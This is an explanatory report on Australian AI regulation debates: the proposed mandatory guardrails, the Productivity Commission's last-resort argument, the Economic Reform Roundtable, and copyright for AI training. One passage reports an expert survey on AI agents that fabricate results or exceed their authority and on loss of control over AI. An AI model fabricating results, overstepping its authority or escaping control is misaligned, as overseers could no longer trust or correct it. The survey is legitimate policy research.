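# The Productivity Commission, Treasury and the debate over AI-specific regulation in Australia

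## The mandatory guardrails proposal and the business case against it, 2024 to mid-2025

In June 2023 the Australian Government published a discussion paper that opened debate on whether to write new laws for artificial intelligence or rely on existing ones. In September 2024 it proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Business groups objected, and in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the proposal.

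The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) drew up the guardrails in consultation with a temporary group of experts in AI, law and governance. The Productivity Commission (PC), which later opposed them, is an independent body with its own Act of Parliament that gives advice and cannot make rules. Jim Chalmers, the Treasurer, heads Treasury, the economic policy department. In December 2024 he asked the PC for five inquiries into raising productivity, including one on data and digital technology. His terms of reference did not mention AI. The PC itself chose to examine AI regulation, partly because industry was calling for certainty, and published its first findings in the interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025).

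Much of the argument is about the difference between AI-specific regulation, which applies because someone is using AI, and technology-neutral regulation, which targets a harm whatever technology causes it. For example, a law against refusing home loans on grounds of race or sex is technology-neutral because it applies to a bank in the same way whether a loan officer, a spreadsheet or a machine-learning model turned the applicant down. An AI-specific rule would make a bank that uses such a model test it, tell applicants about it and certify it before the first decision. A rival bank with a paper scorecard would have none of those duties, even if its scorecard discriminated more.

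### What DISR proposed

The proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), came out on 5 September. Its duties would fall on developers, who build or adapt AI systems, and on deployers, who use them to provide a product or service. For high-risk AI, these organisations would have to:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, covering governance, staff capability and legal compliance.
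2. Run a risk management process that identifies and reduces risks.
3. Secure the system and control the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards.
5. Make sure a human can oversee the system and step in.
6. Tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI generated the content in front of them.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the system's use or results.
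8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment and certify compliance.

DISR had already written nearly the same list as a Voluntary AI Safety Standard. (The PC dates the standard to August 2024, but the Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary* reports that it came out alongside the proposals paper.) The PC pointed out that the lists differ in the tenth item, where the mandatory version replaces stakeholder consultation with a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the other guardrails before it goes on the market. The developer, an outside assessor or a government body could do the assessment. The organisation would have to repeat it periodically, and again after retraining the system or making changes that significantly affect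 compliance. For the bank, this is probably the biggest departure from current practice, since a loan model that staff retrain every quarter could need a new assessment every quarter.

DISR proposed principles instead of a fixed list for deciding what counted as high-risk. An organisation would consider the risk of harm to a person's human rights, physical or mental health or safety, and legal position or something similarly significant. It would also consider harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups, and to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law. Then it would weigh how severe and widespread those harms might be. Software that scans CVs and rules on a candidate's suitability would be high-risk, but software that pre-fills payroll data from timesheets probably would not. DISR mentioned access to finance under legal effects and noted that the EU and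 Canada had identified AI credit decisions as high-risk, so the loan model would very likely have qualified. Principles avoid covering harmless uses by accident, but each firm has to judge for itself whether a use is high-risk. DISR asked respondents whether they would prefer a list.

The principles only work if somebody can foresee how the AI will be used, so DISR treated general-purpose AI differently. This category means models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. DISR reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of a highly capable general model, and that once a risk becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. It therefore proposed to count such models as high-risk by default, whatever a particular customer did with them. It is unclear which models this covered. In one passage DISR confined the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, and in another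 it proposed to apply guardrails to all general-purpose models. It also asked whether to set the threshold by a measure of computing (it suggested 10^25 or 10^26 operations), the advice of a scientific panel, or something else. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* was among the responses that sought clarity on the definitions.

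DISR offered three ways of putting the guardrails into law. Departments could write them into existing laws, sector by sector. Alternatively, Parliament could pass a framework Act containing common definitions and duties, which would have no force until other laws referred to it. Existing regulators would then enforce the duties with their existing penalties. The third option was a stand-alone AI Act, with its own enforceable duties and an independent AI regulator. DISR named no favourite, but its analysis leaned towards the stand-alone Act. It expected the sector-by-sector route to produce silos, and it doubted that a framework Act could cover developers, because many existing laws bind only the businesses that use AI.

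### The government's case

DISR argued that existing law has gaps in how it deals with AI. Legislators wrote many of the laws on the assumption that humans act and decide. The laws mostly respond after harm has occurred, and the opacity of AI models makes it hard to prove what happened. Anti-discrimination law protects the refused borrower on paper, but she will struggle to bring a case if she never learns that a model was involved, or if nobody can reconstruct how it reached its answer. Guardrails 6, 7 and 9 would give her notice, a complaints process and a set of records. This is the most persuasive part of the government's case because here the guardrails support technology-neutral law rather than compete with it.

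DISR also thought voluntary commitments had failed. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, relied on a survey commissioned by the government's National AI Centre. According to his statement in Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* (2024), 78% of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% were right. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 practices in the survey's index.

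The rest of the case was economic. DISR wrote that low public trust was slowing adoption and that guardrails would raise trust. They would also "provide businesses with greater regulatory certainty", because firms would know who in the supply chain was responsible for what. DISR cited a 2023 PC inquiry in support of a risk-based approach. It accepted that record keeping could be a major burden, especially for small and medium-sized firms, but did not quantify it.

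### The business objections

The month-long consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis 2024, *Taking responsibility*). Businesses gave the PC more evidence during its inquiry in 2025.

Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, objected to duplication. In remarks that the PC later quoted, it told the government that financial services already faced "extensive regulatory requirements", many of which would apply to AI anyway, and that an overly burdensome regime would hurt innovation and productivity. This is a fair point for a bank, and DISR partly conceded it, noting that heavily regulated industries such as finance already had obligations supporting responsible use of AI. Under a stand-alone Act, DISR would look for ways to carve out sectors by letting their own laws take precedence wherever those laws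 met or exceeded the new standard. The strength of Westpac's objection therefore depended on how well the carve-outs were drafted, and in 2024 nobody had drafted them. The objection is also weaker in sectors that have little existing regulation to duplicate.

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, made a different complaint, telling the PC that the unfinished law-making process was creating a "wait-and-see" effect and dampening investment. This is plausible, because a company that may soon have to rebuild a product to meet new rules has a reason to put off building it, even if it could work under the final rules. But this is an argument against delay, which the government could end by either dropping the guardrails or finishing them. The AIIA preferred to use existing frameworks and said any new laws should cover only high-risk uses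 until the direction of AI development was clearer. That is fairly close to what DISR had proposed for AI with a known use. Broader warnings about lost investment continued after the proposal ended. In July 2026 the Business Council's chief executive, Black (2026), wrote in *The AI opportunity Australia needs to take* that the wrong settings would push investment and jobs away.

Other firms wanted to know what the rules would mean for them. MYOB, an accounting software company, asked about the status and timing of the guardrails, what counted as a high-risk setting, and where legal risk would sit in the supply chain. The last question matters to a company that builds products on someone else's model and sells them to thousands of small businesses, because it could be a developer, a deployer or both under DISR's draft definitions. Montu, a medicinal cannabis company, said unclear guidelines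 and liability had made it hesitant to adopt AI, and told the PC that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". Montu's main fear was that government would restrict AI in healthcare without properly consulting the sector.

The concern that Australia would fall out of step with its trading partners is harder to attribute to a particular firm. Westpac mentioned Australia's ability to compete internationally, but the PC made the fuller argument that Australia should mostly take its rules from overseas, because it imports much of its AI and its developers want to sell abroad. DISR had a good reply in September 2024, since it had drawn the guardrails from the EU's AI Act and a Canadian bill, partly to spare exporters a second set of requirements. That reply was weaker by mid-2025. The Canadian bill, the closer model for a stand-alone Australian Act, had stalled in parliament before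 Canada's election, and the PC saw few signs of other countries following the EU.

Few of these businesses were asking for no rules at all. AusPayNet, the payments industry body, generally supported the proposed framework in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The Business Council of Australia, which lobbies for large companies, called for "clear, practical" regulation in June 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *Business Council of Australia calls for ‘clear, practical’ AI regulations*. The council's *Accelerating Australia’s AI Agenda* (2025) lists "clear, risk-based regulations" among its actions for the year to June 2026, and an AI safety institute among those for the following year. It also calls for copyright reform and warns that fear leads to over-regulation.

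### What the dollar estimates measure

The most widely used figures in these arguments come from the Tech Council of Australia's *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), a joint report with Microsoft, which sells generative AI. The report analysed the tasks in each occupation and concluded that generative AI could automate 22% of working hours and assist with another 22%. In its modelling, generative AI would add $45 billion a year to the economy by 2030 if adoption were slow, $75 billion if it were medium and $115 billion if it were fast, with 70% of the value coming from higher labour productivity. The Council later told a New South Wales parliamentary committee that the research had not been peer reviewed.

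The Business Council repeated that range and added a figure of $600 billion a year, which comes from a 2019 report by the consultancy McKinsey and covers automation technologies in general, including AI. OpenAI's policy blueprint for Australia, released in mid-2025, used $115 billion a year. The University of Sydney's *Big tech says AI could boost economy* (2025) urged caution about the blueprint's claims because OpenAI has a commercial interest in shaping Australian regulation. In October 2025, a consultant's report raised the estimate to as much as $142 billion a year by 2030. OpenAI funded the report, according to Information Age's *OpenAI spruiks $142b AI opportunity for Australia*, and iStart's *The $142b Australian AI ‘opportunity’* named the AIIA and the Business Council among the collaborators.

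All of these figures measure the benefit of AI rather than the cost of regulating it. DISR itself quoted the $45 billion to $115 billion range in the paper that proposed the guardrails. The $70 billion a year between the two ends would be a cost of regulation only if the guardrails moved Australia from fast adoption to slow. The Tech Council and Microsoft did not try to show that they would, and wrote that the gains would depend partly on how the technology was "regulated and safely managed", a view that supporters of the guardrails could share.

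### The evidence on adoption

If uncertainty about regulation had seriously held firms back, Australia ought to trail similar countries in its use of AI. The PC collected the available comparisons and found a mixed picture:

| Measure | Australia's position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT web traffic, March 2024 (World Bank study) | 15th in the world; top ten per person |
| Adults who had used AI in the past year, 21 countries (Ipsos survey for Google) | 49%, against an average of 48% |
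| Use by employees and students, 13 Asia-Pacific countries (Deloitte) | Below average, and behind New Zealand |
| Growth in demand for AI skills in job advertisements (PwC) | 36% below the global benchmark |
| AI skills on LinkedIn profiles (Stanford University) | Slightly below the global average |

Individual Australians seem to use AI about as much as people elsewhere. The signs from the job market are weaker, but the PC noted that slow growth in AI job advertisements could mean either that Australian firms were late to adopt AI or that they had adopted it early and had less left to do. The World Bank's traffic data predate the proposals paper by six months, so they cannot show its effect, although some kind of AI law had been in prospect since 2023.

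The domestic figures also disagree. The PC cited an estimate that 68% of Australian businesses had adopted AI by March 2023. The Business Council, drawing on DISR research from 2024, reported that a third of small and medium-sized firms, which make up 98% of all businesses, had done so. The two figures almost certainly use different definitions of adoption. The Business Council's figures also suggest simpler obstacles, since more than 40% of these smaller firms had yet to consider AI and nearly a quarter struggled to find the expertise to implement it. Uncertainty about the definition of "high-risk" does not explain why a firm has never considered AI. The wait-and-see effect is more believable for companies such as MYOB and Montu, which were already building or buying AI systems and could name the rules they were unsure about. The PC, which was sympathetic to the complaint, wrote that it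 was "difficult to know" how far such concerns had reduced investment.

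## The Productivity Commission's argument for AI-specific regulation as a last resort, August 2025

The Productivity Commission could not say how far uncertainty about the guardrails had reduced investment, but it recommended that the government stop work on them anyway. Its interim report of August 2025 contained three draft recommendations on AI:

- Recommendation 1.1: The government should complete, publish and act on its reviews of how well existing law copes with AI, and begin any review it had not yet started.
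- Recommendation 1.2: AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. The government should consider it only for uses of AI where it cannot adapt existing rules far enough and where technology-neutral rules are not feasible.
- Recommendation 1.3: The government should pause the mandatory guardrails until the reviews are complete. After that it should apply them only to harms that neither existing law nor new technology-neutral law can deal with.

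The PC set no end date for the pause. It called the reviews urgent, but wanted the government to finish and act on all of them before returning to economy-wide rules. It said AI's risks span health, consumer protection, criminal law, defence, finance, media and intellectual property.

### The steps to a last resort

The Commission bases its argument on the claim that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI made both much cheaper and easier to do at scale. AI's energy demands and potential for copyright infringement continue trends from earlier waves of computing. If AI mostly worsens old harms, existing law probably covers them to some extent, and the government's job is to deal with the added risk.

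The PC uses a gap analysis to find that added risk. A regulator with expertise in the field asks how people use AI, or soon will, and whether this makes the risk of serious harm higher than it would be without AI. It works out who can influence the risk. Then it checks whether existing rules cover the problem, or could do so with clearer guidance, better enforcement or an amendment. If they can't, the government looks for a new law that is technology-neutral, has net benefits and adds as little as possible to what major economies require. It considers AI-specific regulation only if none of these options works. Comparing a proposed law with the requirements of major economies is hard. By the PC's count in December 2025, jurisdictions with broad AI-specific laws produced 35% of the OECD's GDP, and those that had passed no such law produced 49%.

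If a bank used a model to decide on home loans, a regulator would first compare the model with the loan officers and paper scorecards it replaced, since they can discriminate too. If the model made discrimination more likely or harder to detect, the regulator would turn to anti-discrimination and lending law, and might find that guidance on testing was enough. If refused borrowers still could not find out why, Parliament could require all lenders to give reasons for refusals, however they made the decision. A duty that applied only to lenders that use AI would need further justification.

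The comparison with life without AI is the best part of the method, because a rule based only on AI's mistakes could hold back a model that makes fewer mistakes than people do.

### What the guardrails left out

The PC sorted high-risk uses of AI into three classes:

1. Uses that existing law can control, perhaps with changes. The PC put privacy here.
2. Uses that new technology-neutral law can control, such as sexually explicit deepfakes.
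3. Uses that need technology-specific rules, because the gap analyses have found no neutral solution.

The Productivity Commission objected that the guardrails would apply to all high-risk AI, even where other laws already worked or could work. Firms would then have to follow two sets of rules to achieve the same outcome. Treating general-purpose AI as high-risk by default would add to this duplication, because the guardrails might then cover most commercial chatbots, however well existing rules handled them.

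Some of this is true by definition, as the PC acknowledged. A use belongs in the first two classes because other law can handle it, so the guardrails are bound to look redundant there. The classification shows how the guardrails could duplicate other law, but how often they would depends on how many uses fall outside those two classes. The PC named no such uses, leaving that to the gap analyses.

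The PC's best example of duplication is medical devices. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates them, had just finished a review of its rules for medical device software, including AI (listed in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* as *Clarifying and Strengthening the Regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The TGA found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its existing rules. A company legally selling an AI tool that reads scans would therefore probably be meeting the guardrails' aims already, and a mandatory scheme would make it prove this twice. The TGA considered its framework robust and suggested incremental changes, such as ensuring that legal definitions fit AI products. The PC recommended the review as a template for others.

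This is a favourable case, though, because medical devices already have a specialist regulator and demanding safety rules, while software that screens job applicants has no equivalent. The TGA's finding shows that the guardrails would duplicate existing law in medicine, but also suggests that testing, record keeping and human oversight are fairly ordinary requirements for products that can hurt people. The sector carve-outs DISR had planned could also remove much of the duplication.

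The PC cited the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 as an example of new technology-neutral law. AI had made fake sexual images easy to produce, and Parliament responded by banning the sharing of sexual images without consent, whether real or fake. Prosecutors do not have to prove which software made an image, and the offence will still apply when the software changes. But a ban on sharing places no duty on the developer of the app that made the image, whereas the guardrails covered developers too.

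### Evidence that regulation chills innovation

The PC accepted that protecting consumers always stifles some innovation, and wanted the government to do it at the lowest possible cost. Its main evidence of a high cost came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The studies it collected found that, relative to the United States:

- European firms reduced their data storage by 26%.
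- Venture investment in technology fell by 24%.
- The profits of data-intensive firms fell by 1.9 percentage points.

Another study found that the GDPR halved the entry of new apps into the global market. In a survey of companies active on privacy, those with at least 5,000 employees reported an average transition cost above US$3 million, and smaller firms bore a proportionally heavier burden. There was also evidence that firms had shifted from radical to incremental innovation.

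The PC noted that most of the evidence is short-term and that firms may have adapted since. It also said that changes in market concentration may explain some of the effects, though not the overall result, and that comparisons with the United States may understate the damage because many American firms also had to comply with the GDPR.

A bigger problem with applying these studies to the guardrails is that the GDPR is itself technology-neutral. It protects personal data whatever technology a firm uses to process it. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether AI-specific rules do more harm than general ones. They are better evidence against rules that prescribe procedures, such as the GDPR's consent processes and mandatory data protection officers. That counts against the guardrails, and in its final report the PC added the objection that they regulate processes such as testing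 and risk management rather than outcomes. But a heavy technology-neutral law could be criticised in the same way. The GDPR also covers far more ordinary business activity than rules for high-risk AI would.

The PC also disputed DISR's claim that guardrails would give firms certainty. It argued that new rules that overlap with old ones may need testing in court, which could raise uncertainty, and that the government could reassure investors at lower cost by announcing a strong preference for technology-neutral changes within existing frameworks. Such an announcement would help a firm that feared a costly AI Act, but it would do less for the software company MYOB, whose question about legal risk in the supply chain might have to wait until several departments had finished their reviews.

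### Where the $116 billion comes from

The PC weighed the cost of regulation against AI's large potential economic benefits. Studies had estimated that AI would raise multifactor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by between 0.5% and 13% over ten years. The lowest estimate came from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The PC used his method, which multiplies the share of economic activity that AI affects by the productivity gain in that activity, but changed two of his assumptions.

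| Step | Acemoglu | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Multifactor productivity gain over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that this share of tasks would be profitable to automate at 2022 computing prices if each firm built its own system. The PC assumed that half of AI adoption would use custom systems and half prebuilt ones. It expected custom systems to be profitable in 50% of cases, because computing costs were falling by about 22% a year. For prebuilt systems it used 90%, because the study had found that 88% of tasks would be profitable to automate if one system could serve the whole United States. This gives an average of 70%. The change is sensible,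 because few firms build their own chatbots. The PC calculated that a chatbot subscription cost about $40 a month, while a 1% rise in the average worker's productivity was worth $150 a month.

To calculate the gain per task, both estimates start with a labour saving of 21.5%, a weighted average of 27% on easy tasks and 7% on hard ones. Acemoglu assumed that AI saves labour but not capital, so he multiplied the saving by labour's share of income, about 53%. The PC assumed that half of AI uses save both. If eight programmers can do the work of ten, for example, the firm also needs fewer laptops and less office space. The PC's gain is therefore 21.5% for those uses and 11.4% for the rest, an average of 16.4%.

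Most of the difference comes from adoption. With the PC's adoption rate and Acemoglu's gain per task, the result would be 1.6%. The PC also assumed an even split between custom and prebuilt systems. Its estimate would range from about 1.6% if every system were custom to 3% if none were. Even so, 2.3% looks cautious, because most of the other studies had higher estimates and the PC noted that most of the evidence on individual tasks came from earlier AI models.

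The PC divided 2.3% by 0.53, labour's share of income, to estimate the gain in labour productivity. This approximation allows for firms investing more as productivity rises, which gives each worker more capital. The result is 4.3%, which the PC valued at $116 billion of GDP, or $4,300 per person.

The PC described this as an extra $116 billion "over the next decade". That is the increase in annual GDP after ten years, compared with GDP without AI, rather than a ten-year total. Australia's GDP was $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3% of that is about $115 billion, which matches the PC's figure apart from rounding. If the gain built up evenly, the ten-year total would be roughly $640 billion. In its final report, the PC added that even a 0.5% gain in multifactor productivity would be worth about $26 billion.

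Like the industry figures, the $116 billion measures the benefit of AI, not the cost of the guardrails. The PC wrote that it had "not been able to directly estimate" the impact of its AI reforms, and offered the figure as a benchmark. If the guardrails cut adoption by a tenth, from 70% of exposed tasks to 63%, the loss would be about $12 billion a year by the end of the decade, compared with about $1 billion if they cut it by a hundredth. The PC gave no basis for choosing between such figures and did not put a value on the harms the guardrails might prevent.

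### The critics and the PC's replies

According to the PC, most participants who commented on the gap analyses supported them, but participants disagreed about the pause. Business groups generally wanted to delay mandatory rules until the reviews were complete, while many others thought AI was developing too fast for a delay. DIGI, which represents technology companies, asked the government to fund regulators to carry out the reviews. Before the consultation closed, The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) had credited the interim report with the right ambition but called for "greater urgency and realism".

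The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, wanted the government to run the gap analyses while it developed the guardrails. The PC argued in December that the gap analyses should come first, because writing economy-wide rules before finding the gaps risks duplication and high compliance costs for little benefit. This is a good reason not to pass a law before the reviews are finished, but a weaker reason to stop drafting one. The TGA's review, which the PC used as its template, supports the Institute's approach, since the TGA mapped it to the guardrails while DISR was still working on them. Many of the TGA's findings also called for further review or consultation, some of it planned for 2026, so waiting for every agency to finish could take years.

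ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making, argued that opaque systems make existing laws hard to apply, so an overarching AI law is needed to make them work. The PC replied that this is "not true for all laws" and that only a comprehensive gap analysis can show where guardrails add value. That leaves open that the argument is true for some laws, perhaps including the anti-discrimination law that a refused borrower would rely on. Under the PC's method, reviewers ask how the nature of AI might prevent effective enforcement, so the two sides would look for much the same thing. They disagree about which rules should apply until the reviews are done. The PC did not compare the cost to firms of any duplication if the guardrails come first with the harm to people like the borrower from any gap if the reviews come first.

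Gradient Institute, which researches responsible AI, objected that the recommendations are not really about AI. This was largely deliberate. In December the PC defended technology neutrality, arguing that neutral rules stay relevant as technology changes, while technology-specific rules create loopholes and distort the incentive to adopt new tools. The objection is stronger for harms that come from the AI model itself than for those that come from a particular use of it. The PC had listed loss of control and biological attacks among AI's potential harms, but it used more familiar examples, such as deepfakes and energy use, to argue that few risks are new.

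### The AI Legislation Stress Test

Good Ancestors, a charity concerned with humanity's long-term future, responded with a gap analysis of its own. On 19 August 2025 it published the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test: Expert Survey*, by Greg Sadler and colleagues. They asked 64 experts about five threats from general-purpose AI:

- AI agents that do their job badly or fabricate results
- AI agents that exceed their authority
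- misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
- access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons
- loss of control over an AI system.

The experts came "from top universities, law firms and AI labs", according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Their fields were AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law, according to Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025). Neither the team's press release nor its later article in The Strategist, *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), explains how it chose them. The selection matters because Good Ancestors helps to organise Australians for AI Safety and was calling for an AI Act, and experts who take part in a survey run by such a group are probably more worried than their colleagues.

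Between 78% and 93% of the experts, depending on the threat, rated current government measures inadequate. They put the chance of at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years at 40–50% from access to dangerous capabilities and 10–20% from loss of control. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs, which is a low bar for a national risk. More alarmingly, the median expert thought that loss of control, if it caused harm, would kill more than 1,000 people or cost more than $20 billion.

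The survey measures expert opinion, whereas the PC wanted a statute-by-statute review of the law. But the team's main argument does not depend on the percentages. In The Strategist, the team accepted that existing regulators have most AI risks under control and that the TGA is the right body for medical devices. It objected that nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. This is a weakness in the PC's method, because a regulator that reviews the uses of AI in its own field may never examine the model behind them. In December the PC asked agencies to work with the new AI Safety Institute on their reviews, which could help if the institute examines the models.

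In a statement released by Australians for AI Safety, Sadler compared making Australian businesses responsible for faults in a developer's model to telling drivers to install their own airbags. The PC also used cars as an example in December, when it conceded that technology-neutral law is not always enough and cited the design rules that vehicles must meet before import. It did not say whether the same reasoning might apply to AI models, which Australia also mostly imports and which the businesses using them can do little to redesign.

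## The Economic Reform Roundtable and the copyright exception for AI training, from August 2025

Two weeks after the PC published its interim report, the Treasurer took the question of AI regulation to the Economic Reform Roundtable, a meeting of business leaders, unions and other experts at Parliament House from 19 to 21 August 2025. Treasury (2025) described the roundtable's purpose as building consensus on productivity, economic resilience and the budget. The participants agreed to make AI a priority but did not agree on whether Australia needed an AI Act. They also discussed whether AI companies should pay for the creative work they train on, a question the government was still trying to settle in late 2026.

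### Positions before the meeting

Chalmers had signalled a preference for light regulation in June, when Read and Coorey (2025) reported in the Australian Financial Review that he was focused on raising productivity rather than establishing guardrails. They placed him closer to business than to the unions. On 6 August, Chalmers (2025), in *Press conference, Canberra*, described his approach as a "sensible middle path" between the "let it rip crowd" and people who pretend they can turn back the clock, a position almost everyone in the debate could claim. His comments on the PC were more revealing. He called its broad directions "largely consistent" with his own, but would not commit to its gap analysis or to any other specific recommendation in a draft report.

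The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) wanted the government to make employers consult staff before introducing AI tools, according to SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'*. The ACTU had also proposed "AI implementation agreements" to protect workers' rights. When a journalist asked whether the middle path included these agreements, Chalmers said only that he listened to both unions and groups like the Tech Council. ACTU secretary Sally McManus said at the Roundtable that she was not calling for "over-regulating" AI. Business groups repeated their warnings against more regulation.

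Labor was divided too. Ed Husic, who had been industry minister when DISR proposed the guardrails, was now on the backbench and still calling for an AI Act. An August news story, *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI*, reported that the opposition had accused the government of sending mixed messages.

### What the Roundtable decided

The annotated agenda in Treasury's *Economic Reform Roundtable* (2025) lists a 140-minute session on AI and innovation on the second afternoon. Robyn Denholm, who chaired a government review of research and development, and Ming Long, who chaired the national science agency, CSIRO, joined as guests for that session. Danielle Wood, the PC's chair, had given the day's opening presentation, and Chalmers, in his prepared remarks, called the PC's interim reports "key inputs" to the discussion. McManus and Scott Farquhar, the chair of the Tech Council, also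 took part, as did the four employer groups that appeared afterwards in the Business Council of Australia's *Joint press conference with BCA, ACCI, AI Group, COSBOA* (2025).

Chalmers (2025), in a second *Press conference, Canberra*, on 21 August, announced the results:

- AI became one of ten "reform directions" for the government.
- Tim Ayres, the industry minister, would speed up the national AI plan. The government released it on 2 December, as Treasury (2026) later recorded.
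- As part of that work, Ayres would develop national-interest principles for data centres.
- Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the public service, would speed up a separate plan for its use of AI.
- The government would carry out a gap analysis to see whether existing legislation could meet its objectives or whether it needed "one overarching bill".

The last item left open the main dispute, between the AI Act that unions wanted and a narrower plan to close gaps in existing law. Chalmers said the participants had moved "a little bit closer together" on regulation but did not yet have a unanimous view. The ABC's live coverage, *That's the end of our live coverage*, also reported no settlement. The actions Chalmers listed did not include compulsory consultation with workers. Employers and unions came closest to agreement on skills, where both broadly supported several recommendations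 from a government study of AI and the workforce.

The gap analysis was partly a win for the PC, since Chalmers had declined to promise one two weeks earlier. But he described a choice between existing law and a single Act, without the PC's presumption against AI-specific rules, and did not say whether work on the guardrails would pause.

### Copyright and the location of training

Technology companies had mostly asked the government to rely on existing law, but on copyright they wanted to change it. Creators defended the law as it stood. The Copyright Agency, which licenses the work of authors and publishers, told the PC that the Copyright Act was already "sufficiently technology-neutral" to support licensing for AI.

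To train models on huge collections of text, images, music and video, developers have to copy each work at least temporarily. Under the Copyright Act, only the copyright holder can make or authorise copies, with exceptions for purposes such as parody and study. A developer that copies a novel onto a server in Melbourne to train a model therefore needs a licence. If it copies the same novel in Virginia, Australian law does not apply, and the author would have to sue in an American court. By May 2025, more than 40 lawsuits had been brought over whether the American doctrine of fair use permits this copying.

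Most AI training happens overseas. The Productivity Commission cited an estimate that the United States has just under three-quarters of the world's AI chip capacity, while all countries outside the United States, China and the EU, including Australia, together have about 7%. An Australian exception would therefore mainly affect whether developers train models in Australia in future. Australia's decision would neither legalise nor stop copying in the United States.

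In its interim report, the PC asked for views on a fair dealing exception for text and data mining (TDM). The exception would let developers copy works without permission or payment, as long as the use was fair in the circumstances. A court might consider how the copying affected the market for the work. If a publisher was already selling licences for AI training, for instance, free copying would be harder to defend. Developers might therefore still need paid licences for some uses, but nobody would know which ones until courts had decided some cases or Parliament had written clearer criteria.

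### The arguments over an exception

Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian, called for an exception in July 2025, and OpenAI and Google also wanted one, according to iTnews' *Government rules out AI training exemption in copyright laws*. He argued that Australia could host data centres for all of South-East Asia, but that its copyright law was "out of sync" with the United States and Europe and discouraged even Australian companies from training models at home. Microsoft told the PC that an exception would help other sectors, including scientific research and healthcare.

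Farquhar was right that other countries have exceptions, but those exceptions are a weak guide to what Australia should do now. The PC found that only Singapore had introduced one with AI training in mind, and that no country had added one since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In Europe, rights holders can opt out of the general exception, but the law sets no standard way of doing so. A report for the European Parliament concluded that the exception "neither reliably permits nor clearly prohibits AI training".

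The economic case for an exception was also weak. The PC found no modelling of how a copyright change would affect AI investment in Australia. In the United Kingdom, consultants estimated that a commercial exception would raise investment in related activities by £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion, which the PC called "very modest" for an economy of that size. The comparison is imperfect because Britain already had an exception for non-commercial research, so Australia would be making a bigger legal change in a smaller economy. Electricity prices and the supply of skilled workers also influence where companies train models. Most of AI's economic benefits will come from using models, which Australians can do wherever the models were trained, so very little of the PC's $116 billion estimate depends on an exception.

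Creators wanted both payment and control. The Australian Publishers Association argued that free copying would weaken the case for investing in new books. Two recording industry bodies warned that weaker copyright would devalue an $8.78 billion music industry. One of them, ARIA (2025), summed up its principles as "consent, control, and compensation". Both bodies said that direct deals let rights holders set conditions as well as prices. In one such deal, the AI company ElevenLabs agreed to stop users of its music generator from entering artists' names or song titles.

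Some requests for an exception were narrower. CSIRO wanted one for non-commercial research because it could not confidently rely on the existing exception for research and study. A schools copyright group complained that the licence covering education requires payment even for online material with no commercial value. These cases are more sympathetic than a technology company's, but other participants pointed out that research models can later become commercial products.

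At the Roundtable, McManus and Farquhar agreed to try to design a model for paying creators whose work trains AI. SBS reported that McManus called this a "breakthrough". The agreement was only to look for a scheme, but it was a notable step for Farquhar, who had argued for a copyright exception the month before.

### The government rules out an exception

The government had never supported the idea. Ayres said on 6 August that it had no plans to change copyright law for AI, according to Copyright Agency (2025), and Chalmers said the same day that the government had not been working on changes. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland formally ruled out a text and data mining exception in a media release on 26 October, as MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* records. The Tech Council and the Business Council had both sought the exception, according to Limelight's *Australian government rules out text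 and data mining TDM exception*.

The next morning, Rowland confirmed in *ABC Radio Interview* that the government would not be "entertaining" an exception. The PC had only asked for views on an exception, but the host told listeners that it had recommended one. The mistake is understandable because the PC had recommended changes to copyright law in 2016. Rowland did not correct the host directly, but said that the report was interim and that the PC was still consulting.

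Rowland asked the Copyright and AI Reference Group, which brings together creators, collecting societies and technology companies, to work out what to do instead, but she set no deadline. The group would look at collective or voluntary licensing, how copyright applies to material made with AI, and a small claims forum for low-value infringements. When the host asked whether authors could refuse to let AI companies use their books at all, Rowland said the law offered some avenues but people disagreed about whether it was clear enough.

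### Why the PC chose to wait

The PC published its final report on 19 December, as noted in Ashurst's *AI and Copyright*. After hundreds of submissions on the exception, it concluded that any change to copyright law would be premature. It divided training material into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free to use | Works out of copyright; some openly licensed material | No further licence needed |
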